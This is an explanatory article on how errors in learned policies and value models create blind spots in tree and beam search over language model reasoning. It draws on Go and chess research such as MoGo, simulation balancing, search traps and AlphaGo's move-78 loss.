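# Blind spots in search over language model reasoning guided by learned policies and value models

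## How does a learned model guide a search over reasoning steps?

A large language model solves a mathematics problem by writing a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest version it never goes back, so an early mistake tends to spoil the rest of the solution. Guided search methods have the model write several possible continuations, score them, and spend more computation on those that score well. Much of the technique comes from programs that play chess and Go. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of guided search in mathematics, programming, retrieval and software agents. In mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the final answer, the survey puts the typical reported gain from tree search at 10 to 40% over a single greedy attempt.

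A learned model called the policy proposes the next reasoning step, and another learned model often scores what the policy has written. Both make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are consistent. Each time the search runs, the same kind of good step gets a low score or never comes up, yet the search's own statistics look normal. These errors are called blind spots, and a more exact definition follows the explanation of how the search works.

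### Reasoning as a tree

If two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 20, what is the sum of their cubes? One approach is to find the numbers first. They are the roots of t² − 10t + 20 = 0, which are 5 + √5 and 5 − √5. Their cubes are 200 + 80√5 and 200 − 80√5, which add up to 400. The other approach avoids finding the numbers by using the identity x³ + y³ = (x + y)³ − 3xy(x + y), which gives 1,000 − 600 = 400. Most people would use the quadratic, but it is easy to make a mistake when cubing its roots. The second approach takes one line if the solver thinks of the identity.

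The possible solutions form a tree. The root is the problem statement, each branch is a possible next step (a sentence, say, or a line of algebra), and each node is a partial solution, the problem plus every step so far. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) formally defines a state as the text so far and an action as a step appended to it. A finished solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer and its reasoning are correct, and 0 otherwise. An unfinished solution has value 1 if at least one continuation leads to that reward. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) calls a partial solution that can still reach the correct answer a valid path. Both openings to the cubes problem are valid paths, but "The numbers are 4 and 6" is not, unless a later step retracts it.

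The policy assigns a probability, called a prior, to each possible next step before the search explores it. For the cubes problem, suppose the policy assigns 0.98 to openings that set up the quadratic and 0.02 to the identity. These invented figures illustrate how differently the methods treat a good step with a low prior.

### From repeated sampling to beam search

The simplest method, repeated sampling, uses only the policy as a guide. The policy writes k complete solutions independently, and success is measured by coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of the k solutions is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01, this is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500.

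*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates coverage by drawing m solutions to each problem, counting the r correct ones, and computing 1 − C(m − r, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k solutions picked at random from the m are all wrong. Averaging the result over problems gives pass@k. On a sample from MATH, a set of competition-style problems, coverage for the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000.

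Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled solution is correct, even if no one can tell which one. In best-of-N, the policy writes N solutions, a verifier (any scorer of partial or complete solutions, learned or exact) rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest rating. If the verifier rates individual steps, the designer also has to decide how to combine the ratings. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the last step's score as the score for the whole solution, then adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer. In either case, the verifier runs only after the policy has finished writing the solutions, so a low score can keep a solution from being chosen but cannot stop the policy from writing it.

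Step-level beam search uses the verifier while solutions are still being written. In the version that Yu, Li and Wang describe, the policy writes K candidates for the first step, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best b and prunes the rest. The policy then extends each survivor in K/b different ways, which makes K candidates again, and the cycle repeats until b complete solutions remain. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes experiments that keep 4 partial solutions and expand each into as many as 12, so at the widest setting the search discards 44 of 48 candidates at every step. Pruning keeps the policy from using tokens to finish solutions that have already gone wrong, but it is permanent. If the identity scores below the quadratic openings at the first step and the beam is full, the search cannot return to it later.

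Lookahead search is a variant of beam search meant to make the scores more accurate. Before scoring a candidate, Snell and colleagues let the policy write up to k further steps, without randomness, and use the verifier's score at the end of that continuation. This takes k + 1 times as much computation as plain beam search. The score also depends on the continuation, so a good step can get a low score if the policy makes mistakes in the steps after it.

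### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search scores each partial solution once, while Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) returns to the root many times and adds a little to the tree and its statistics each round. A round has four phases.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves from child to child by a rule that weighs how well a child has done against how seldom the search has tried it.
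2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the tree it adds new children. With a language model, these are steps sampled from the policy.
3. **Rollout.** The policy writes on from a new node to a final answer, and a verifier scores the result. The continuation itself does not join the tree.
4. **Backpropagation.** Every node on the way back to the root adds one to its visit count and updates its average score.

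When the budget runs out, the search usually picks the child of the root with the most visits. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains that visit count is preferred to average score because a high average may come from a few lucky tries, while a high visit count means that the average stayed high over many tries.

The selection rule matters most. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. In Plaat's notation the search moves to the child j with the largest value of

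w_j / n_j + C · √(ln n / n_j)

Here w_j is the number of wins in rounds that went through child j, n_j is the number of visits to that child, n is the number of visits to its parent, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is larger for children with a high win rate. The second is larger for children with few visits, and increasing C gives it more weight.

For example, let C = 1, and suppose child a won its only visit while child b lost its only visit. They score 1.83 and 0.83, so the search visits a next. Even if a wins every visit from then on, the second term for b keeps growing. Once the parent has ten visits, b leads 1.52 to 1.51, and the search tries it again. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that, with a finite number of actions at each node, the rule never stops exploring any of them, and that the chance of choosing a wrong action at the root approaches zero as rounds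 accumulate. But the theorem is about real payoffs. If a learned model supplies the payoffs and consistently overrates one line of play, the same averaging will settle on that line.

UCT treats all untried children alike, which is wasteful when a policy already has an opinion about them. PUCT puts the prior into the rule. The best-known use is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe. At each node their search takes the move with the largest value of

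Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the rounds that went through the move, P is the move's prior, n is its visit count, N is the total number of visits to all the moves at that node, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. AlphaGo Zero also uses no rollouts. Instead, a single neural network takes the new position as input and returns both the priors for the next moves and an estimate of who will win.

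The prior has a large effect on how long an unlikely move waits for its first visit. In the cubes problem, suppose values run from 0 to 1, c = 1, the quadratic opening averages 0.6, and untried steps start at Q = 0. The identity, with its prior of 0.02, then gets its first visit only after about 1,000 rounds. With a prior of 0.002 it would wait about 90,000, because the wait grows roughly with the square of 1/P. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics, with c between 1 and 4, but even at c = 4 the identity, with its prior of 0.02, waits about 140 rounds. The wait is also sensitive to the starting value. If untried steps started at the average of their siblings, the identity would get its first visit after about 50 rounds.

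### Where the guide acts

The guide is the policy, value model or verifier that determines where the search directs its effort. It affects which steps the policy proposes, which partial solutions the search keeps, and what value those partial solutions are given. Methods differ in how much they leave to the guide in each of these choices.

| Method | Steps proposed | Partial solutions kept | Value of unfinished work |
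|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Policy | All | None needed |
| Best-of-N | Policy | All; the verifier chooses at the end | None needed |
| Beam search | Policy | The b with the best scores | Verifier's score, once |
| MCTS | Policy | All, but weak ones get few visits | Average over rollouts or value-model estimates |

The third point is ambiguous because a score for an unfinished solution can measure two different things. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) distinguish them in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. A process reward model (PRM) evaluates whether the steps so far are correct, while an outcome value model predicts whether the solution will end in a correct answer.

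Their value model learns from final answers alone, so nobody has to label individual steps. The policy writes many solutions to each training question, and each solution is labelled 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every step inherits the label of its solution. Training minimises the squared difference between the model's score for each partial solution and that label. The score that minimises this error is the average label of the sampled solutions that begin with that partial solution. If 100 sampled solutions open with the quadratic and 60 of them reach the correct answer, 400, the best score for that opening is 0.6. The score therefore estimates the probability of success from that point.

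The value model's estimate of 0.6 for the quadratic opening reflects how often this particular policy gets the cubing right. Cinquin and colleagues instead define value by whether *any* continuation succeeds, which gives the opening a value of 1. A PRM would presumably also score the opening near 1, because it contains no error. But it could score "y = 10 − x, and therefore x = 10 − y" just as highly, a step that is correct but makes no progress. The same score can therefore be accurate or badly off, depending on what the designer meant it to measure. A false negative is a correct step or valid path that the guide scores as bad, and a false positive is a wrong step or solution that it scores as good.

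In practice the labels overlap. Snell and colleagues call their scorer a PRM, but they trained it on the results of rollouts from each step, so by their own account its scores estimate future reward under the base policy. Both types are still used for beam search. In the 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the outcome value model stayed competitive with scorers trained at the step level, though the paper's own method beat it by 4.9% at the widest expansion on both test sets.

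### Listing moves and sampling steps

Unlike a search over mathematical reasoning, AlphaGo Zero's search receives a list of the legal moves in each position, and its tree has a branch for every one, at most 362 counting the pass. Silver and colleagues exclude none, not even moves that earlier Go programs had always ruled out as foolish. A move with a tiny prior may go unvisited for a long time, but it has its own P and n in the tree, and its bonus grows each time the search visits another move from the same position.

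Nobody can list every possible next step in a proof, so a search over language model reasoning considers only the steps it samples. In their MCTS experiments, Cinquin and colleagues sampled 8 steps from the policy. If the policy gave the identity a prior of 0.02, 8 samples would miss it 85% of the time. It would then have no node or visit count, so neither UCT nor PUCT could select it, however many rounds the search ran on those eight children. The guarantee that Kocsis and Szepesvári proved would still hold for the actions in the tree, but it would not cover the missing step.

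Game researchers ran into the same difficulty whenever there were too many actions to list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, assumes a list of actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) adapted MuZero to search over a sample of actions and correct for how the sample was drawn. Such a correction can reweight the sampled actions but cannot add actions that the sample missed.

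The size of the search space has also been a practical obstacle for language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, lists MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because text generation has an exponentially larger search space than chess. The report adds that the value model guides every step, so its quality limits the quality of the result, and the team found a good one hard to train.

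### Blind spots and random misses

A blind spot is an error that the guide repeats when the search runs again on the same problem or similar ones, and that can't be detected from the statistics the search collects. Those scores, averages and visit counts would be the same whether the path the search passed over was worthless or the only way to the answer.

Each condition can hold without the other. For example, a search might draw 8 first steps and happen to miss the identity. This error is invisible because the search's statistics contain no trace of it, but it does not recur reliably. Ten fresh runs would find the identity at least once with a probability of about 80%, and fifty runs almost certainly would, so more computation repairs this kind of random miss. Alternatively, the policy might get the cubing wrong every time and the verifier might give every result a low score. This error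 recurs, but anyone reading the low scores of the surviving solutions can tell that something is wrong.

Suppose a beam search is in the same position, with a verifier that reliably underrates the identity. The policy proposes the identity in some runs, but the verifier always ranks it below the quadratic openings, and the search prunes it before its value becomes clear. The surviving candidates score well. Both conditions hold, and running the search a hundred times gives the same decision each time. A beam wide enough to keep every candidate would keep the identity, but the verifier would no longer guide the search. Yu, Li and Wang call this a selection failure, as opposed to a generation failure, in which no valid path is among the candidates. To tell the two apart, they had to complete the candidates many times and compare the results with an answer key, which a search on a new problem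 does not have.

The line between blind spots and random misses is less sharp for the policy. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability will reach full coverage, meaning it solves every problem at least once, if it can draw unlimited samples. In principle, then, every miss by such a policy is random. But their results on a set of competitive programming problems show that even 10,000 samples can leave most problems unsolved. The small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% coverage with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000, while every model in the older Pythia family, which they suspect had less code in its training data, stayed at zero. Whether a step counts as a blind spot of the policy therefore depends on how many samples the search can draw. A search that draws eight will almost never find a step that would take a million samples to appear.

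## Why can a stronger simulation policy make a game search weaker?

In Monte Carlo tree search, the simulation policy plays the rollouts. A stronger simulation policy can make the search weaker, even though its more realistic games would seem to help. In 2007, two researchers working on Go found policies that beat another policy in over 90% of direct games but made the search much weaker than that policy did.

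The cause is rollout bias, the difference between the average result of a policy's rollouts from a position and the position's true (minimax) value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. With unlimited time, UCT overcomes this bias because its tree eventually reaches the end of every line of play. No practical search of a game like Go gets that far, so its statistics depend on rollouts and include their errors.

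### A better player in a worse search

Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, worked with MoGo, then the strongest program for Go on a 9×9 board. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. MoGo ran UCT with a hand-coded simulation policy. Gelly and Silver wanted to learn a policy instead, using as little Go knowledge as possible. They used a value function, trained on self-play games, that adds up weights for small patterns of stones and converts the total into a probability of winning. A policy based on this function is more likely to choose moves with higher values, but it includes some randomness because otherwise every rollout from a position would be the same game.

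The learned policies were much stronger players than MoGo's handcrafted policy, winning over 90% of their direct games against it when they played with little or no added randomness. Gelly and Silver then put the best learned policy into a full UCT search and played it against GnuGo, a conventional Go program, with 5,000 rollouts per move. The search won 9.38% of its games with the learned policy, 48.62% with MoGo's policy, and 8.88% with completely random rollouts. The difference between the learned policy and random rollouts was within the margin of error.

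The learned policy was also far slower than MoGo's, at about 150 rollouts per second against 4,300, but speed can't explain the result because every search had the same number of rollouts. Accuracy is a better explanation. Gelly and Silver ran 1,000 rollouts from each of 200 positions with hand-labelled values and compared the average result with the label. With the right amount of randomness, the learned policies were more accurate than random play, but they never came close to MoGo's policy. The policies' relative strengths stayed about the same when they played each other from these positions, so the learned policies were not unusually weak there.

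The comparison is slightly blurred because the version of the policy used in the search had the amount of noise that gave the most accurate rollouts, not the highest win rate. Noise makes a policy play worse, but Gelly and Silver still call this version objectively stronger than the policy that guided the search better. They suggest that each policy leads to its own typical games, and that its predictions are less accurate if those games favour an outcome that would be unlikely under good play.

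The same learned values did help when Gelly and Silver used them to set a starting value for each new move in the tree. The starting value counted as if it came from 50 rollouts, and MoGo's policy still played the rollouts themselves. In an improved version of the search, this raised the win rate against a harder setting of GnuGo from 60% to 69%. Real results outweigh a poor starting value after a few hundred visits, but a simulation policy affects every result throughout the search.

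### Bias, strength and balance

Suppose z is the result of one rollout from a position and V* is the position's true value. If the search averages N independent rollouts, the expected squared error of the average is

(E[z] − V*)² + Var(z) / N

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the error from sampling a finite number of games. More rollouts shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first.

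Suppose move A wins with perfect play and move B loses, but the simulation policy wins only 40% of its rollouts after A and 50% after B. A search that runs 10 rollouts after each move and picks the move with more wins, breaking ties at random, chooses A about a third of the time. With 100 rollouts each, it chooses A about 8% of the time, and with 1,000, almost never. The extra rollouts make the win rates more stable but also make the search more likely to choose the losing move.

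Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, use this to explain why playing strength is the wrong thing to optimise. They define the error of a move as the change it makes to the position's true value,

δ_t = V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

where s_t is the position before the move and s_{t+1} the position after it. A perfect move has δ = 0. Values are always from the same player's point of view, say Black's, so a mistake by Black makes δ negative and a mistake by White makes it positive. From these errors they define two quantities:

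- J = E[δ_t²], the average squared error of a single move. A policy is strong if J is small.
- B = E[(E[δ_0 + δ_1 + … + δ_{T−1}])²], where the inner average runs over rollouts of T moves from one position and the outer average over positions. A policy is balanced if B is small.

J squares each error before averaging, so errors cannot cancel. B adds the errors first, so a mistake by Black cancels an equally large one by White. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, which leaves only the final result minus the value of the starting position, z − V*(s_0). B therefore equals the mean squared bias, the part of the error that more rollouts cannot remove.

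A perfect policy has J = 0 and B = 0, but one imperfect policy can have a lower J than another and still have a higher B. Silver and Tesauro illustrate this with an artificial game of 100 moves whose true value is 0. In one version, both players are strong, but one loses an average of 0.1 points per move and the other loses 0.2. Over 50 moves each, this difference shifts the average result 5 points from the true value. In the other version, both players are weak and lose an average of 0.5 points per move, so their errors cancel on average. A single rollout is about equally unreliable in both versions, because the weak players' results scatter by about 5 points around the true value. Averaging 30 rollouts reduces that scatter to about 0.9 points but doesn't reduce the strong players' 5-point error.

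Silver and Tesauro trained simulation policies for Go on 5×5 and 6×6 boards to test the idea on real games. Each policy had 107 adjustable weights for the same small patterns of stones. They trained some policies for strength, either by copying an expert's moves (apprenticeship learning) or by rewarding wins in self-play (reinforcement learning). They trained others with two new methods that reduced imbalance, either over the whole rollout or over each pair of consecutive moves. The balancing methods estimated the unknown true values using deep searches by Fuego, an open-source Go program.

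Each policy then entered a tournament twice, once playing its own moves directly and once as the simulation policy in a search. The search was deliberately simple and built no tree. It ran 100 rollouts for every legal move and picked the move with the most wins. The table gives the Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Simulation policy | 5×5 direct | 5×5 in search | 6×6 direct | 6×6 in search |
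|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
| Apprenticeship learning | 671 | 1107 | 569 | 1047 |
| Reinforcement learning, stopped early | 816 | 1234 | 531 | 1104 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Balancing whole rollouts | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |
| Balancing pairs of moves | 720 | 1357 | 444 | 1109 |
| Fuego's handcrafted policy | 356 | 689 | 374 | 785 |

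The two rows for reinforcement learning come closest to a controlled experiment, because they share the same method and weights and differ only in the amount of training. On 5×5, between 20,000 and 100,000 training games, the policy's own rating rose from 816 to 947, while the rating of the search that used it fell from 1234 to 1159. These ratings imply that the later policy would beat the earlier one in about 68% of direct games, but its search would win only about 39% against the earlier policy's search. The same happened on 6×6, where the early version had 10,000 games of training. Silver and Tesauro also tracked the rollouts' error during training, which fell at first but began to rise after about 20,000 games. They think the policy had become too deterministic, settling on winning moves and losing the spread of outcomes that makes an average informative.

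Fuego's handcrafted policy is another case. It plays far better than a random policy, but on both small boards, search did worse with it than with random rollouts. Silver and Tesauro discuss this result only as a sign that handcrafted patterns don't transfer between board sizes.

### Does balance explain search strength on larger boards?

In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, Huang, Coulom and Lin applied simulation balancing to Erica, a strong Go program with a full tree search, rather than to a treeless search on a 5×5 board. They used Erica itself to evaluate the training positions. On the 9×9 board, Erica won 69% of its games against Fuego with a policy trained to imitate strong players, and 78% with a balanced policy. The 78% figure is among the best from the many training settings they tried, so it is probably somewhat high, but most of the settings with the same reward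 scheme and learning rate also beat 69%.

Balancing produced weights that look odd to a Go player. The balanced policy favours some shapes so ugly that the imitation policy almost never plays them. Huang and colleagues could not explain most of these preferences, but they tentatively guess that the moves, though bad in a real game, make the rollout more likely to end with the correct groups of stones alive.

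The gain did not carry over to the full 19×19 board. There the balanced policy, with weights from 9×9, won 33.2% of games against GNU Go, and the imitation policy won 42.0%. It is unclear from this test whether balancing on the larger board would have done better.

In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller tried to measure balance more directly. They defined a blunder as a mistake that reverses the result of the game, so a rollout with an even number of blunders ends with the right winner. They removed one rule at a time from Fuego's simulation policy, had each version play 100 games against itself on the 9×9 board, and counted the blunders. If balance determined search strength, the versions with more games containing an even number of blunders should have produced stronger searches.

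The experiments showed no appreciable correlation between how often games had an even number of blunders and how well the search played. The most striking case came from removing the rule that rescues stones under immediate threat of capture. Without that rule, 85 of 100 games had an even number of blunders, up from 72 with the full policy, but the search won only 18.2% of its games against the version that used the full policy.

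This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, although the test was crude. The games started from an empty board, where the positions differ from those at the edge of a search tree. The blunder count was also unreliable. In some positions a single point decides the fate of a group, and neither side's policy recognises it. Black and White then take turns missing it, each miss counts as a blunder, and whether the two sides' totals come out even depends on how many other moves are available. Fernando and Müller predicted search strength better, though still imperfectly, from the average number of points that a policy's move loses in positions from real games. Among similar policies, the one that makes smaller mistakes often makes the better search, and the surprising results come from policies whose mistakes are small but favour one side.

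### When the order of the moves survives

A search can choose the best move even when its value estimates are heavily biased, if the bias is the same for every move. In the example above, rollouts that gave A 40% and B 10% would be just as wrong about A, but the search would choose it. James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017) argue in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that a simulation policy's success depends on whether the best action gets the highest estimate, even if every estimate is wrong. They study only single-agent problems, so their results are especially relevant to reasoning.

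One of their examples is a walk along a line numbered 0 to 10, where the aim is to reach 10 in as few steps as possible. The best route from 5 takes 5 steps, while a walker who steps left or right at random needs 80 on average. But the random walker needs 68 steps on average from 6 and 90 from 4, so even though these estimates are far too high, they still correctly rank 6 as the better next step.

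This works because neighbouring positions on the line have similar values. James and colleagues show that random rollouts still rank the best action first if the true value changes slowly enough between similar states, compared with the gap between that action and the others. They call such problems smooth. In their grid world experiment, random rollouts ranked the best action first less and less often as nearby squares were made to behave more differently.

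James and colleagues then tested simulation policies that favour some actions over others. The test problem was a tree with five actions at each node and a height of five, in which the middle action was always best. They sampled rollout actions from a bell curve and varied both its centre (which action the policy favoured) and its width (how consistently it favoured that action). For each setting, they ran UCT on 10,000 such trees with only 30 iterations per move, to imitate a problem much too large to search fully.

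Narrow curves centred on the best action gave the best results, and very wide curves did about as well as random rollouts. Narrow curves centred on a wrong action did worst, and were worse than random rollouts. James and colleagues compare the simulation policy to a prior in statistics, where a confident prior takes a lot of evidence to overturn. A random policy is also biased, but it is not confident, so the search can correct it sooner.

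Informed rollouts can still be well worth using. In a deeper tree, with ten levels and five actions per node, James and colleagues compared random rollouts with a policy that chose the best action 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. With the informed policy, UCT chose the right action more often at every budget they tried, up to 50,000 simulations per move, and approached perfect play sooner. They add that random rollouts may be useless in very large problems because they sample so little of the space that their average carries almost no information. The experiments are artificial because the same action is best at every node, so a biased policy is wrong in the same direction everywhere. A real policy would be biased only in some places, which is harder to detect.

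### Traps and averages

Chess often violates the smoothness condition. Two moves can lead to nearly identical boards, one safe and the other lost within a few moves. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call the second kind of position a search trap. A move leads into a level-k trap if the opponent can then force a win within k moves, counting both sides' moves. Traps are uncommon in Go, where territory usually builds up gradually, but more common in chess, where a single checkmate ends the game. In about 12% of the grandmaster games they sampled, the position after 47 moves, again counting both sides', contained a trap of level 5 or less.

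Ordinary minimax search finds a shallow trap by checking every reply. UCT often misses it because it averages the results of the replies. If one reply wins for the opponent and thirty don't, the average after the bad move looks much like the average after a good one. On a scale where −1 is a certain loss, UCT valued a move into a level-5 trap at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search inside the trap, so every iteration passed through it, and allowed UCT ten times as many nodes as minimax needed. UCT's estimate went to −1 for the level-3 trap but stayed above −0.15 for the level-5 trap. For the level-7 trap, UCT found the loss in some runs but not others, and it spent about 95% of its effort deeper in the tree than the opponent's winning line it was missing.

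A trap doesn't have to lose the whole game. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) define a soft trap as a position in which the opponent can force a large advantage by some measure, such as winning a rook. They looked for positions where searches two and eight moves deep disagreed widely about the value of the best move, and found at least one soft trap in 52% of 50 complete grandmaster games. That is the share of games, not positions, but a long game offers dozens of chances for a soft trap, so a program that misses them will probably run into one sooner or later.

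The same work shows how expensive an early misjudgement can be. Suppose a node has had n visits with an average result v, and the search then discovers a continuation that always wins, worth +1. The number of further wins it needs before the average reaches a threshold τ is

n · (τ − v) / (1 − τ)

After 1,000 visits averaging 0, raising the average to 0.7 takes about 2,333 straight wins, or 4,000 if the earlier visits averaged −0.5. The right answer is already in the search tree, but the earlier visits still hold the average down. Taking the best result instead of the average would avoid this delay, but Ramanujan and colleagues warn that such a rule tends to be brittle.

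A stronger simulation policy improved evaluations and helped with traps in at least some cases. Ramanujan and colleagues had two minimax players, each looking two moves ahead, play the rollouts from a typical grandmaster position. These rollouts ranked the moves in nearly the same order as a search eight moves deep, and random rollouts agreed with that search much less well. In another position, the minimax rollouts exposed a soft trap that a single two-move search had missed, presumably because the players could punish a mistake within two moves.

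Averaging can mislead a search even when its evaluations are good. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, built artificial two-player games in which they could set how often a wrong move loses. When every wrong move lost, UCT made worse decisions with more search, at every setting of the exploration constant in their main experiments. They also proved that with enough exploration this happens even if the search receives the exact value of every position it visits. Deep in the tree, the averages below good and bad moves become almost equal, and a broad search gathers more and more of these uninformative averages. When only half of the wrong moves lost, the effect almost vanished. Because the games are artificial, how often this happens in real searches is unknown.

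### What changes without an opponent

A language model working on a mathematics problem has no second player, and Silver and Tesauro's idea of balance no longer applies. Suppose a path has value 1 if it can still lead to a correct answer and 0 if it cannot. A step from a valid path either keeps the value at 1 or drops it to 0, and no step from a dead end can raise it. A mistake that the model might still retract leaves the path valid. Any step that changes the value therefore lowers it, and nothing later in the rollout can cancel the loss. For rollouts from a valid path, the average result is the probability that the policy finishes correctly. The bias is that probability minus 1, so it shrinks only if the policy makes fewer mistakes.

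The search traps also depend on an opponent who looks for the refutation, as does part of the search effort they require. Ramanujan and colleagues show that an opponent can keep steering the search into new branches. If the winning plan depends on a choice at depth 20, the winner may have to find it along 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different paths. A single agent can stay on one promising path, so the difficulty depends on the number of critical choices rather than their depth.

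The error formula for rollouts and the slow recovery of averages also apply when there is no opponent. In chess, the average hides the one reply that refutes a move, so the search overrates the position. In reasoning, the search instead underrates a step when the average hides the only continuation that works. If rollouts are scored by an exact check on the final answer and the reasoning, they can only underrate a step, because a dead end never earns a reward. A learned verifier at the end can be wrong in both directions, and a process reward model trained on step labels from rollouts can learn the rollouts' errors.

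James and colleagues' argument about ranking applies directly, but random rollouts, the safe option in their experiments, won't work here because random strings of tokens almost never solve a problem. The rollouts have to come from a policy that strongly favors some continuations over others. Gelly and Silver's surprising result, that a stronger simulation policy can weaken the search, could therefore also occur with a single agent. In the earlier problem about two numbers and the sum of their cubes, more training might raise the policy's success rate after the quadratic opening from 60% to 90% but lower its success rate after the identity from 30% to 1%. The policy would then solve more problems of this kind on its own. But on a related problem where only the identity works, and where the policy has the same success rates after it, 16 rollouts from that step would all fail 85% of the time,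 up from about 0.3% before the extra training.

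## How did neural game programs overlook good moves?

Neural Go programs guide their search with move priors from a policy network and estimates of who is winning from a value network. They can overlook a good move because its prior is so low that the search doesn't try it, or because a wrong value estimate leads the search to drop it after trying it. More computation eventually overcomes a low prior, and the amount needed is easy to calculate. It corrects a wrong value estimate only if the tree grows deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

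### How long an unlikely move waits

The PUCT rule adds a bonus of c · P · √N / (1 + n) to each move's average value, where c is a constant, P is the move's prior, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a Go program that uses this rule with c = 1.1.

Suppose one favourite move has had every visit so far and holds nearly all the prior probability. The search has no value yet for an untried move, so it assumes one, say 0.1 below the favourite's. It first tries that move when

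1.1 · P · √N > 0.1 + 1.1 · (1 − P) · √N / (1 + N)

The left side is the untried move's bonus. The right side is the assumed gap plus the favourite's own bonus, which shrinks as the search visits that move more often.

| Prior of the untried move | Visits to the position before the search tries it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12 |
| 1% | about 240 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 0.01% | about 850,000 |

Once N is large, the favourite's bonus hardly matters, and the wait is roughly (0.1 / (1.1P))² visits. The formula has a square because the untried move's bonus grows only with √N and has to make up the fixed gap in value assumed here. With no gap, the wait would be about 1/P, or 10,000 visits for a prior of 0.01%. Wu's rule for KataGo gives an untried move a lower starting value than this example does, up to 0.2 below the average for the position. That would raise the waits to about 510 visits at 1% and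 3.3 million at 0.01%.

With unlimited search, PUCT favours the moves with the best values, whatever their priors, but real searches are limited. AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero, used 800 playouts per move in training, and in the example above 800 visits to a position are too few to try any move with a prior below about 0.45%. If the overlooked move is an opponent's reply in a position that receives 1% of the search, the whole search has to be a hundred times larger to give that position 800 visits.

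After visiting a move once, the search may not return to it. The first visit halves the move's bonus and replaces its assumed value with the network's evaluation. If a move has a 1% prior and the network rates it 0.3 below the favourite, the search visits it again only after about 3,400 visits to the position. In informal tests, Wu noticed that random noise in the priors sometimes led the search to a good move, but a poor first evaluation then kept it from looking further. From visit counts alone, it is hard to tell whether the search neglected a move because of a poor first evaluation or a low prior.

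Training can also make a low prior persist. KataGo's policy is trained to match the distribution of visits in its own searches, so if the search never visits a move, the next version of the policy learns to give it a low prior too. The noise is meant to interrupt this cycle.

### Why AlphaGo searched with its weaker policy

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, had two policy networks of the same design. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how they were trained. The first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played online, and its top choice matched the human's move in 57% of new positions. The second started as a copy of the first and improved through reinforcement learning in self-play until it won more than 80% of its games against the first.

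The search nevertheless worked better with priors from the network that imitated humans. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The PUCT calculation shows why that could matter. If the winning move is the policy's second choice, the search tries it after 12 visits when its prior is 10%, but only after 10,000 when its prior is 0.1%. Without search, a policy can play well while giving its second choice almost no probability, as long as its first choice is usually right.

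The paper doesn't measure how varied the two networks' priors were, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. Rollout bias can't account for the result, because a much faster and less accurate policy played the rollouts instead of either network.

AlphaGo's value network did judge positions better when it learned from games played by the stronger policy. The best version of AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, and it won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two. This suggests that the two evaluation methods made partly different errors.

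### Lee Sedol's move 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and won four. It lost the fourth game after Lee's unexpected move 78. After the match, Google, which owned AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

This figure may have been the move's prior. In the published version of AlphaGo, the priors came from a network that predicted human moves, and such a network would produce a figure like this. But Google's post doesn't say how the company got it. If it was the prior, and the other assumptions in the example above were roughly right, AlphaGo would have needed about 850,000 visits to the position after its own move 77 before it considered Lee's reply.

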